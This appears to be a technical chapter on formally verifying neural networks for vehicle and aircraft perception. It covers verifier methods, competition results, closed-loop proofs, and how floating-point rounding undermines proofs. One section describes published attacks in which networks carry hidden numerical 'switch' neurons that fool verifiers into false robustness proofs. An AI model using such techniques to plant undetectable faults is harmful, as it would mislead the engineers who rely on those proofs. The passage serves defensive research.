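The simplest method uses intervals. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2, which doesn't prove the property. This is abstract interpretation, as in the analysis of the box filter, and it fails for the same reason: separate ranges don't capture the fact that *x* and −*x* can't both be 1.

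Splitting the input at zero solves the problem. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is always 0 and the first is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* lies between −1 and 0, the roles are reversed and *y* is still at most 1. The two cases cover every input.

Linear bounds prove the property without a split. Between −1 and 1, the straight line (*x* + 1)/2 never falls below ReLU(*x*), and (1 − *x*)/2 never falls below ReLU(−*x*). Therefore

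*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1.

The *x* cancels because the lines, unlike the intervals, show how each neuron depends on the input. For any ReLU whose input *z* ranges from a negative number *l* to a positive number *u*, the upper line is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

Linear bounds are still approximate. At *x* = 0, the true value of *y* is 0, but the bound allows 1. In a deep network such gaps add up from layer to layer, and the final bound may be too loose to prove anything. The best verifiers therefore combine linear bounds with splitting, in a procedure called branch and bound:

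1. Calculate linear bounds for the whole set of inputs. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a neuron whose input could be positive or negative, and treat the two cases separately. In one case the ReLU passes its input on unchanged, and in the other it gives zero, so neither needs an approximation at that neuron.
3. Calculate new bounds for each case, and keep splitting the cases that remain unproved.
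4. Stop when every case has a proof, when one of them yields a counterexample, or when the time runs out.

A neuron whose input is always positive or always negative never needs a split. With *n* undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and more than 10¹⁵ for 50. Good bounds settle most cases early, so real runs need far fewer. A larger ε widens the range of every neuron's input, which leaves more neurons undecided. The time a proof takes therefore depends on the set of images as well as on the size of the network.

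A verifier can also split the input ranges, as in the example, but this works only for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes for five inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 pixels.

### From a collision adviser to image networks

The first method that Bloomfield and colleagues describe worked on a network with fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. A later one handled six layers with hundreds of neurons, but it assumed that only some of the neurons mattered for each input. Reluplex, published in 2017, is the best-known early tool. Its designers used it to prove properties of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

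ACAS Xu already existed as a large lookup table, which the networks were meant to replace. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so an engineer can write a requirement such as "if the other aircraft is close on the left, do not advise a left turn". Bloomfield and colleagues thought Reluplex was promising for functions that already have this kind of specification, perhaps including some of an autonomous vehicle's planning, but not for cameras or lidars.

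Verifiers have become much faster since then. The original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The same problems are now a routine benchmark of 186 questions about 45 networks with 300 neurons each. In 2026, three tools answered all the questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, often in about two seconds.

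The competition runs every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part that year. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, when it had 3,373 questions. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It answered 3,164 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

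Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool. It answered 3,108 questions and made no errors. A deliberately simple tool, which looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Most of the progress has therefore been in proving properties, which is what an assurance case needs.

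Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One new tool did so 955 times, largely because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. The winner made one error, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool declares a property true. Until then, the cart's engineers could give a verifier the low tool confidence level that depends on a separate proof checker only if they chose one of the few tools that write out their proofs.

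### The largest perception networks

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on the main benchmarks for image networks.

| Network | Weights | Image size in pixels | Average time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a classifier for photographs | 138 million | 224 × 224 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 100% of 18 |
| Two classifiers for the CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 32 × 32 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 80% of 200 |
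| A classifier for TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 64 × 64 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 89% of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 32 × 32 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 62% of 200 |
| A reduced YOLO detector | Far fewer than YOLOv2 | 52 × 52 | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 92% of 72 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 80% of 45 |
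| Indoor classifiers under camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 32 × 56 | 3.5 minutes | 93 | 6 | 99% of 100 |

VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the winner solved every query about it. The queries cover changes ranging from one pixel to the whole image, and a small enough change leaves few neurons undecided. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but harder to verify, because they multiply varying quantities together and use functions that straight lines approximate less closely than they do ReLU.

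The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect. ACT also made ten errors on other benchmarks.

The traffic-sign results are the most discouraging for a road vehicle. The best of the three networks recognises 96% of German signs in ordinary tests. The 45 properties allowed each pixel to change by between 1 and 15 brightness levels. No tool proved any of them, and the winning tool found counterexamples for 36.

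None of these percentages measures how many ordinary images a network handles robustly, because the designers chose difficult questions. Ladner and colleagues provide that information for another benchmark, which has six classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. For changes of two brightness levels, the best result was a proof for 66% of the images, from a network that classified 84% of the unaltered images correctly. For changes of eight levels, the best result was 35%, from a network that classified 57% of the unaltered images correctly. Classifiers trained without this aim commonly exceed 95% accuracy on the same images, so a team that wants proofs may have to accept a less accurate detector.

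Tools cannot yet prove properties of networks with inputs as large as the cart's. A Collins Aerospace benchmark uses a network with 1.2 million input numbers, compared with the cart's 921,600. Four tools answered all six questions about it, but every answer was a counterexample rather than a proof.

### The case against robustness proofs

Bloomfield and colleagues objected in 2020 that they could not find a safety claim for which local robustness would be evidence. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

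1. Engineers can't list all future inputs. A proof covers the surroundings of images they already have, and the image that causes an accident may not lie near any of them.
2. Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of what people see, so no choice of ε separates harmless changes from important ones.
3. The property assumes an attacker who must alter an image without anyone noticing. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can simply cover the sign.
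4. Local robustness therefore supports no claim about the safety of an autonomous vehicle.

The premise about future inputs is correct. If the cart's test set contains no wheelchair users at dusk, 10,000 proofs around its images will not establish how the network handles such people. Ordinary tests on those images have the same limitation, and they cover only 10,000 single points, while the proofs cover a small region around each. The premise therefore implies that robustness proofs are not enough, but not that they are worthless.

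A change to an image that the detector should ignore can measure the same distance as one that removes a pedestrian. One common measure of distance squares the change in each pixel value, adds the squares and takes the square root. Brightening the cart's whole image by 5 levels gives a distance of 5 × √921,600 = 4,800, though a person would hardly notice. Suppose the image also shows a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 60 tall, with a coat of brightness 60 in front of a wall of brightness 140. Painting over the pedestrian with the colour of the wall changes 3,600 values, three per pixel, by 80 each. The distance is 80 × √3,600, which is also 4,800.

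The competition's measure limits the largest change to any one number, so it does separate these two cases. However, if the camera shakes and the image shifts sideways by one pixel, the numbers at the edge of the coat change by 80, and a proof for ε = 2/255 doesn't cover this harmless movement.

The premise about attackers is the weakest. Every camera adds a little random noise to each pixel even without an attacker, and the competition's measure describes this kind of change well. A detector that stops detecting a pedestrian because of two levels of noise is unsafe. The noise can exceed two levels in poor light, so engineers would have to measure it before choosing ε.

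### Changes with a physical meaning

One reply to the objection is to verify the network against changes that happen on the road instead of arbitrary pixel changes. Brightness is the easiest to handle. An engineer can put a step in front of the network that adds the same number of levels, *b*, to every pixel, and have the verifier check every *b* from −20 to 20. The set of images then has one dimension instead of 921,600, which makes it feasible to verify larger changes. The fog formula from the metamorphic tests could work in a similar way, with visibility as the only unknown, if the engineers know the distance to each point in the scene. A proof would cover every visibility in the range, not only the values that someone tries in a test.

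Camera movement is harder, because pixel values don't change linearly as the camera moves. In the indoor benchmark, researchers used a dense three-dimensional scan of each room to calculate the range of values each pixel could take during a small movement. The verifier then had to cover every image within those ranges. It resolved 99 of the 100 questions, but the movements were tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards. To cover the 17 centimetres between two of the golf cart's images, engineers would need more than 8,000 proofs for movements of that size for each image.

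*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) concerns how the image of a flat surface, such as a runway, distorts when the camera moves or turns. One of its test cases is a network that classifies images by whether a runway is visible. The researchers shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels because current verifiers can't handle larger ones. They also left out every image in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels. This makes the two categories easier to separate but removes the cases where a landing aid's output is most likely to be uncertain.

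When a change to an image has no convenient formula, researchers can train a generative network to produce the altered images and attach it to the network under test. One competition benchmark does this for handwritten digits that lean to one side, and six tools answered all 72 verification questions. A proof obtained this way covers only the slanted digits that the generator can produce.

### Proofs about detectors

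Most robustness proofs concern classifiers, which give one answer per image. The reduced YOLO in the competition gives five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 in all. The property to be verified is that at least one box still reports the same object with a high enough score after any permitted change to the image.

For the cart, this would mean that a little noise can't make the detector miss a pedestrian it finds in the recorded image. The property allows false boxes elsewhere, which could make the cart brake unnecessarily. It also covers only the network's raw output, so the box filter could still remove the pedestrian's box.

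Aircraft landing aids often detect keypoints, such as the corners of the runway, and calculate the aircraft's position from them. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents runway images for training and testing, cites work by Kouvaros and colleagues that proves robustness for such networks. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies keypoint detectors against joint specifications, which cover all the points together. Joint specifications suit landing aids better because small errors in the four corners may cancel out or combine into a large error in position.

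Local robustness can therefore support a limited claim in an assurance case. The cart's engineers might claim that, for 9,000 of 10,000 recorded site images, no brightness change of up to 20 levels makes the trained model lose a labelled pedestrian. That would be direct evidence against one kind of failure, and the engineers could use the 1,000 unproved images to decide where to test next. They would still need other evidence that the images represent the site, that brightness changes there stay within 20 levels, and that the proof still holds with the deployed model's rounding. Local robustness alone is weak evidence of safety, as Bloomfield and colleagues argued, but they were wrong to conclude that it supports no claim at all.

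### Replacing the camera with a generator

A robust detector can still be wrong, and an occasional error may be harmless if the detector corrects it on the next image. Safety depends on what the vehicle does, so several teams have tried to prove properties of the whole loop, in which the camera takes an image, the network interprets it, the controller steers and the vehicle's new position determines the next image. This is hard because nobody has an exact formula for the images a camera will take.

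Much of this work uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a runway or taxiway. From the image of a wing-mounted camera, it estimates the aircraft's distance *p* from the centre line and its heading error θ. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a version in which the controller sets the steering angle to

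φ = −0.74*p* − 0.44θ.

Their proof works as follows:

1. They took 10,000 images from a flight simulator, with the aircraft at different positions and angles on a 200-metre stretch of one runway.
2. They trained a generative network to draw the image for a given *p* and θ. Two further numbers account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
3. They attached the generator to TaxiNet. The combined network has four inputs instead of a whole image.
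4. They divided the possible positions and headings into small cells, and used a verifier to find the range of steering angles in each cell.
5. From the equations of motion, they calculated which cells the aircraft could enter next, and repeated this step by step.

Researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and approaches the centre within a few seconds, for every image the generator can produce. Combined networks like this one have since become easy for verifiers. In the 2026 competition, nine tools answered all 60 questions about one of them.

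The main assumption is that the generator can produce every image the camera might capture. If the simulator images didn't include a certain shadow or a wet runway, the proof probably doesn't cover it either. To measure this gap, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. This check is sensible, but it relies on pixel distance, which can be the same for erasing a pedestrian as for slightly brightening the image.

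The team also had to simplify the problem. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) points out that the original images had 200 × 360 pixels in colour, while the proof uses 8 × 16 pixels in grey. This reduces each image from 216,000 numbers to 128. The team replaced its first generator with a smaller one that imitates it.

### Emergency braking

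Cai and colleagues applied the idea to a car that must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. The network estimates the distance from a simulated camera image of 32 × 32 pixels, and another network sets the braking force 20 times per second. They divided starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. With a generator for grey images, their method gave no answer for 38% of the cells.

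In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in the other 3,464. They simulated many drives from each cell to look for collisions. If they found none, they calculated forwards from the cell to see where the car could end up, and backwards from a collision to see where it could have started.

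Many of those collisions would happen even with perfect perception. At full braking, the simulated car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second it needs about 25 metres to stop, so it would hit an obstacle 20 metres away. On this calculation, a collision is unavoidable from roughly 32% of the starting states, which accounts for most of the 35% of cells in which the team found one.

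The generator is a serious weakness of the complete result. Its images scored only 0.449 for similarity to images from the driving simulator, on a scale where identical images score 1. Akinwande and colleagues say it reproduces the average brightness of a scene but loses its structure. They therefore built a better generator for colour images, which scored 0.823. Its variable inputs stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so engineers can say which conditions a proof covers. With this generator they have obtained answers for 82% of the cells so far, and they estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

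To make the colour version manageable, the team replaced the network that estimates distance with a simpler one. Here too, the network that was easier to verify was less accurate. Its average error is 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original. In about ten hours of computing, the team could verify 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with the original.

Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the generator, and that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera. Both generators also imitate a simulator, so two gaps separate the proof from a real camera, one between the generator and the simulator and one between the simulator and the camera.

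### Replacing the camera with error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid generated images altogether. They ran a full-size TaxiNet, with 24 layers and colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, on 11,108 labelled images from their industrial partner. They divided the heading into three ranges, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and counted how often the network confused them:

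| True heading | Estimate 0 | Estimate 1 | Estimate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| 1 | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| 2 | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the true heading is in range 0, the network is right in 4,748 of 7,035 cases, a probability of 0.675. The team calculated similar probabilities for the distance from the centre line. They then replaced the camera and network with a random draw from these probabilities, and added simple models of the controller and the aircraft. A program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate the exact probability that the modelled aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees.

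The method works for a network of any size because the model contains only the network's error rates. It gives a probability instead of a guarantee, and checking a safety target such as "less than one failure in a given number of hours" requires a probability.

However, Păsăreanu and colleagues make the strong assumptions that the labelled images are independent samples of the conditions in operation and that those conditions never change. The calculation also treats errors on successive images as independent, so if the network is wrong 32.5% of the time in heading range 0, the probability of five errors in a row is 0.36%. But successive images look almost the same, so if low sun causes one error, it will probably cause the next four as well. An aircraft that steers by the same wrong estimate five times is also in more danger than one whose errors vary.

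The simple model can also miss rare errors. The table contains no case of heading 1 mistaken for heading 2, so the model gives that error a probability of zero. But with 2,101 images, a true rate of up to about 0.14% would be consistent with seeing none. The team therefore also calculated confidence intervals, which give a range for the final probability.

A guard checks each image against rules extracted from the network. It accepted 82.1% of the images. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after several rejections in a row it stops or moves to a safe state. If rejections were independent, three in a row would happen about 0.6% of the time, but low sun would make such runs more frequent.

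*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) removes one of these weaknesses by measuring error rates separately for each environmental condition, so that plentiful daylight images can't hide a high error rate at dusk. Engineers then need enough labelled images for every condition and must know which conditions to expect.

### Runway detection at full size

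Formal proof still has a small role in the assurance of complete landing systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) says that formal analysis can't be applied directly to a learned component, so in practice its assurance is often reduced to "evaluation on held-out data". The researchers propose monitoring the features the network computes between input and output. They concede that they cannot yet fully explain how a deep network reaches its decisions.

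*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with detectors of any size. It enlarges each predicted box by a margin calculated from labelled images. With 999 such images, for example, engineers would calculate how far each box must grow to contain the whole runway and use the 950th smallest of these margins. In a new image, the enlarged box then has a probability of at least 95% of containing the whole runway.

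The guarantee requires the new image to come from the same conditions as the 999 images. It is also an average over all images, so the method could fail on every approach in fog and still reach 95% if fog is rare. And 95% is far below the reliability that aviation requires, although a wider margin raises it. With 999 images, the method can guarantee a probability of at most 99.9%, and the margin is then the largest that any of the images needed.

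## Whether a proof about the network holds for the deployed program

Suppose a verifier proves that no brightness change of up to 20 levels lowers a pedestrian's score to 0.50 or less. The proof concerns a mathematical function *f* that adds and multiplies without error. The cart runs a program, *f̂*, that computes almost the same function. The proof carries over to the cart if, for every image *x* in the set,

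*f*(*x*) − |*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| > 0.50.

If the lowest proven score is 0.5001 and the program can differ from the function by 0.0003, the cart may compute 0.4998 and ignore the pedestrian.

The deployed program differs from the network's mathematical function because it rounds and because quantisation changes the weights. Rounding errors also vary between computers. *TAO* (2025) attributes this to differences in the order of sums, the merging of operations and the scheduling of parallel work. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) gives an example of merging in a 24-bit number format, which computes *ax* − 1 with *a* = 1 + 2⁻⁹ and *x* = 1 − 2⁻⁹. The exact product *ax* is 1 − 2⁻¹⁸, but numbers just below 1 are 2⁻¹⁶ apart in this format. A separate multiplication therefore rounds the product to 1, and the result is 0. Many chips can merge the multiplication and subtraction and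 round only once, which gives −2⁻¹⁸.

Most verifiers also calculate with rounded numbers, so they can be wrong even about *f*. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, among the tools that ignore rounding both in the network and in their own calculations.

### False proofs about ordinary networks

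Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these errors can produce false proofs. They attacked MIPVerify, which turns a robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver. Their networks were ordinary in the sense that nobody had built them to mislead a verifier. The attack works as follows:

1. Take a test image that the verifier declares robust, and dim it until the verifier only just declares it robust.
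2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Change the pixels of that image at random by up to 0.0000002, on a scale from 0 to 1, until rounding errors in the real program tip it into the wrong answer.

They tried 32 images from each of two datasets with five of PyTorch's methods for computing a convolution. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that contradicted the verifier's proof. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

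CROWN, an older verifier based on linear bounds, gave no false proofs for the same dimmed images because its bounds were too loose to prove any of them robust. Jia and Rinard had to design a special network to get a false proof from it.

Murray measured how much the problem matters for ordinary networks at realistic distances, using a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so only rounding in the network can make its certificates false. Murray's search found 30 false certificates for each of three small image classifiers, but they covered only minute changes to the image, with a total distance of at most about 0.000002. At the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3, with the original and changed images both restricted to 8-bit pixel values, the search found no false certificate for any test image.

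The search could have missed some false certificates, and the classifiers were much simpler than a camera detector, but the result suggests that 32-bit rounding rarely invalidates a proof about a network that the engineers trained themselves. Lower precision is riskier. When the same classifiers ran with 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at distances of 0.0004 to 0.009, thousands of times larger than with 32-bit numbers.

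### Networks built to fool a verifier

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding error as large as necessary. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network around a neuron that computes

ω − ω + 1,

where ω is larger than 2⁵³, the point at which 64-bit numbers can no longer represent every whole number. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The verifier's solver uses a different order, loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0. The neuron therefore acts as a switch that the verifier considers permanently off.

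MIPVerify failed to detect the switch with each of three solvers at every setting the team tried. A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the file, so the team also spread it over 20 layers, where the typical weight is about 6.5. All three solvers missed the switch in more than 90% of these disguised networks, and they missed it every time at larger values of ω.

The team then added the switch to a handwritten-digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the classifier shifts its answer to the next digit. An attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, enough to trigger the switch in any image, so the true error rate under attack was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

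Zombori and colleagues also found a defence. They changed every weight at random by up to one part in a billion, so that the two large weights no longer cancel. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. In about half of the altered networks the switch stays off permanently, and in the others the verifier can detect it, as it did for 98.3% of the test images. They expect that other numerical attacks would still work against this defence.

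Murray describes a later attack by Szász and colleagues, triggered by the computer rather than the image. The network misbehaves only when the computer adds numbers in a certain order or uses a certain number format. For example, a switch in the network could compute 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸, which gives 0 or 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, depending on the order. The detector could then pass every test on the engineers' desktop computer and fail on the cart's chip. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot detect this switch, because the exact result is always 1.

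Murray altered three classifiers to show that an exact-arithmetic verifier can issue false certificates for a network that runs in 32-bit arithmetic. In the digit classifier, Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

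The danger therefore depends on where the weights came from. The golf cart used a YOLO network that other people had trained, so its engineers could not rule out manipulation and would need a proof that accounts for rounding.

### Outward rounding

With outward rounding, a verifier rounds the lower end of every range down and the upper end up. Suppose the exact upper limit of a wrong category's score is 0.5004, and the verifier keeps three decimals. Ordinary rounding gives 0.500, which would falsely prove that the score never exceeds 0.500. Outward rounding gives 0.501, so the proof correctly fails.

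This protects the verifier's own calculation. To cover the deployed program too, the verifier must widen each range by the rounding error that the program could make at that point. ERAN, a set of verifiers based on abstract interpretation, can do this, but the widening grows from layer to layer. Murray ran ERAN's graphics-processor version on five image classifiers and measured the share of images that were both correctly classified and certified. When ERAN ignored rounding in the network, the share was 97% for the digit classifier and between 41% and 74% for the other four. When it allowed for 32-bit rounding, the share fell to 90% for the digit classifier and to 0.02% or less for the others.

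Jia and Rinard add that such a proof holds only for the method of calculation that the verifier assumed. If a library switches to Winograd convolution or a shorter number format, someone has to adapt the analysis.

### An added error margin

Murray's own method adds the rounding errors together and subtracts them once, at the end. It starts from the network's lead, the difference between the scores of the top category and a competing one. The certificate requires

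lead − *L*·ε − (*E*₁ + *E*₂) > 0.

Here *L* is the fastest rate at which the lead can change in exact arithmetic, and ε is the largest distance allowed between the recorded image and an altered one. *E*₁ bounds the rounding error for the recorded image, and *E*₂ bounds it for every altered image within distance ε.

Suppose the deployed program gives a lead of 0.90, *L* is 2 and ε is 0.3. Altering the image can reduce the lead by at most 0.60, which leaves at least 0.30. If *E*₁ is 0.05 and *E*₂ is 0.06, rounding can reduce the lead by at most another 0.11, so at least 0.19 remains and the certificate is valid. If the lead were 0.68, only 0.08 might remain before rounding is counted. A certifier that ignored rounding would accept the image, but Murray's would not certify it, because rounding could reduce the lead by 0.11.

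The error limits build up layer by layer because each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds rounding errors of its own. If each layer at most doubles the incoming error and adds up to 0.001, the limit after three layers is 0.007. The mathematical argument holds for any order of summation, but the machine-checked proof covers only one.

The method rejected all the false certificates described above. On five of six networks, it certified at most about 6 percentage points fewer test cases than exact arithmetic would allow. On the sixth, for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the certified share fell from 46% to 19%. Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the actual rounding error raised the share to 33%. Murray attributes the loss to the size of the input compared with the permitted change. For the same permitted change, the loss would probably be greater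 for a camera image of 921,600 numbers than for a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072.

Murray's tool handles only networks of fully connected layers with ReLU activations, so it cannot yet certify a detector such as YOLO. It also certified nothing with 16-bit numbers.

An informal margin does not give the same guarantee. Engineers might prove robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claim it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn against this, because the engineers have not shown that the margin is large enough to cover the rounding error.

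### Verifying the network that actually runs

Engineers can avoid much of the problem by verifying the quantised network. Whole-number sums don't depend on their order, so the verifier and the program can agree exactly if both also handle overflow and rescaling in the same way. Jia and Rinard suggest a similar approach for floating-point hardware. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the hardware's error is always below 0.004, an exact 0.37 comes out between 0.366 and 0.374, and rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 restores it.

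A proof about the original network may not hold for the quantised one. Some tools calculate how much the two can differ, but Murray notes that these tools usually assume exact arithmetic for both.

Another approach is to translate the network into C and use a general program verifier that models floating-point numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight such tools on 912 questions. None correctly proved more than 76 properties. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375, most of them counterexamples, but it also reported 69 violations that did not exist. PeSCo wrongly declared up to 27 properties true. According to Murray, the largest network in the collection had 170,000 weights, far fewer than a modern detector has.

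### Proof certificates

A verifier can also write out its proof as a certificate for a separate program to check, and that program can be far simpler than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible, because it is a complex library that runs on several platforms.

The two-neuron network from the earlier proof shows what a certificate can look like. Its output is *y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with *x* between −1 and 1, and the property is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. When *x* is positive or zero, *y* equals *x*, so a counterexample would have to satisfy both

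*x* ≤ 1 and −*x* ≤ −1.5.

The certificate for this case is a pair of multipliers, 1 and 1. The checker multiplies each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives 0 ≤ −0.5. This is impossible, so no counterexample exists in this case. The case where *x* is negative works the same way, and the checker confirms that the two cases cover every input.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states the general rule. The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative and that, when the multiplied inequalities are added together, all the variables cancel and the number left on the right is below zero. Finding the multipliers may take hours, but checking them requires only multiplication and addition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes doing this check with exact fractions, so that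 nobody has to trust the solver.

The program that checks a proof must itself be reliable. The verifier Marabou produces proof certificates, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that its built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers. Researchers have since built and formally verified a checker for such proofs.

Certificates can also be extremely large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary steps, which made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and shortened checking by 30% to 88%, though the verifier took 7% to 20% longer. Existing tools also cannot write certificates when they replace a large network with a simpler approximation, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains.

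A checker that uses exact arithmetic would stop the attack by Zombori and colleagues, because ω − ω + 1 is exactly 1 and there can be no valid certificate for any other value. It would not stop Murray's attack, in which the statement about exact arithmetic is true but the deployed program behaves differently. For a floating-point network, engineers therefore need an error margin as well as a certificate.

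### Proving the compiler

All of these methods assume that the compiled program carries out the network's operations as written. Engineers can test this by comparing the trained and deployed models, or they can try to prove it.

A verified compiler comes with a proof that every program it produces behaves as the source code specifies. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved it correct in the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq). Urban and Miné describe the proof as a massive effort, but it creates no extra work for engineers who use the compiler. In aviation, results about source code do not count for the machine code unless the compilation is certified too. CompCert therefore allows engineers to rely on what Astrée and Frama-C prove about the C code when they make claims about the machine code. Its guarantee does not apply if the source contains undefined behaviour,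 so Astrée has to rule that out first.

For a small network, the cart's engineers could generate plain C with ACETONE and compile it with CompCert. They would still have to review the generated C, because CompCert's proof starts from the C code, not the network. CompCert also produces code only for ordinary processors, not graphics processors.

Translation validation checks each compilation separately. After the compiler runs, a validator tries to prove that the output computes the same function as the input, and engineers reject the program if the validator can't. The compiler may contain faults, as long as none of them affects this program. The validator has to run again after every change, and it may fail to find a proof for a correct program.

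Whether a validator detects a fault can depend on how it models arithmetic, as two of the silent faults in Google's XLA compiler show. In one, the compiled code should have added two partial sums but kept only the second. A validator would detect this even if it treated every number as exact, because *a* + *b* and *b* are different functions. In the other, the source program subtracted a 16-bit rounding of *x* from *x*, and the compiled code skipped the rounding. A validator that models rounding would detect the difference, but one that treats every number as exact would obtain *x* − *x* for both programs and accept the faulty one.

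Because fast compilers reorder sums, a validator for floating-point layers would also have to prove a limit on the difference instead of strict equality.

Cano and colleagues describe tests for the XLA compiler, not proofs. Their AI agents draft compiler fixes, each with a test that fails without the fix and passes with it, and other agents then look for mistakes in the fix.

### Networks in proof assistants

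Researchers have also written neural-network software inside proof assistants, where they can run a program and prove theorems about it in the same language. An early example is Certigrad, which Selsam, Liang and Dill built in the proof assistant Lean in 2017. Certigrad trains networks, and its developers proved that the gradients it samples are correct on average. The proof uses real numbers, while the program uses floating-point numbers and an unverified library for array arithmetic. The proof would exclude an error in the gradient calculation, but it would not have caught the radar module that read the wrong coordinates, because a badly designed network can still have correct gradients.

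*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) stores a network as one graph of operations and uses that graph to run, train and verify it. This removes the export step, which might give a verifier a slightly different network. The size of each array is part of its type, so the program has to state when it stretches one array to match another. This would expose the accidental mismatch between labels and predictions that PyTorch accepts. TorchLean also checks certificates from other verifiers against the graph. Its connections to graphics processors remain unverified, and the developers label them as such.

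FloatLib covers the arithmetic below the level of the network. Each of its certified implementations is proved to return exactly the specified result for every input, including infinities and other special values. George and colleagues also ran more than 102 million comparisons with a standard test program and found no differences. FloatLib runs as software, so it can provide a reference for an unusual 8-bit format, but it does not prove that a chip follows that format.

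| Work | Operations covered | Number formats | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certigrad | Gradients of training programs | Real numbers in the proof | Ordinary processors, with an unverified array library |
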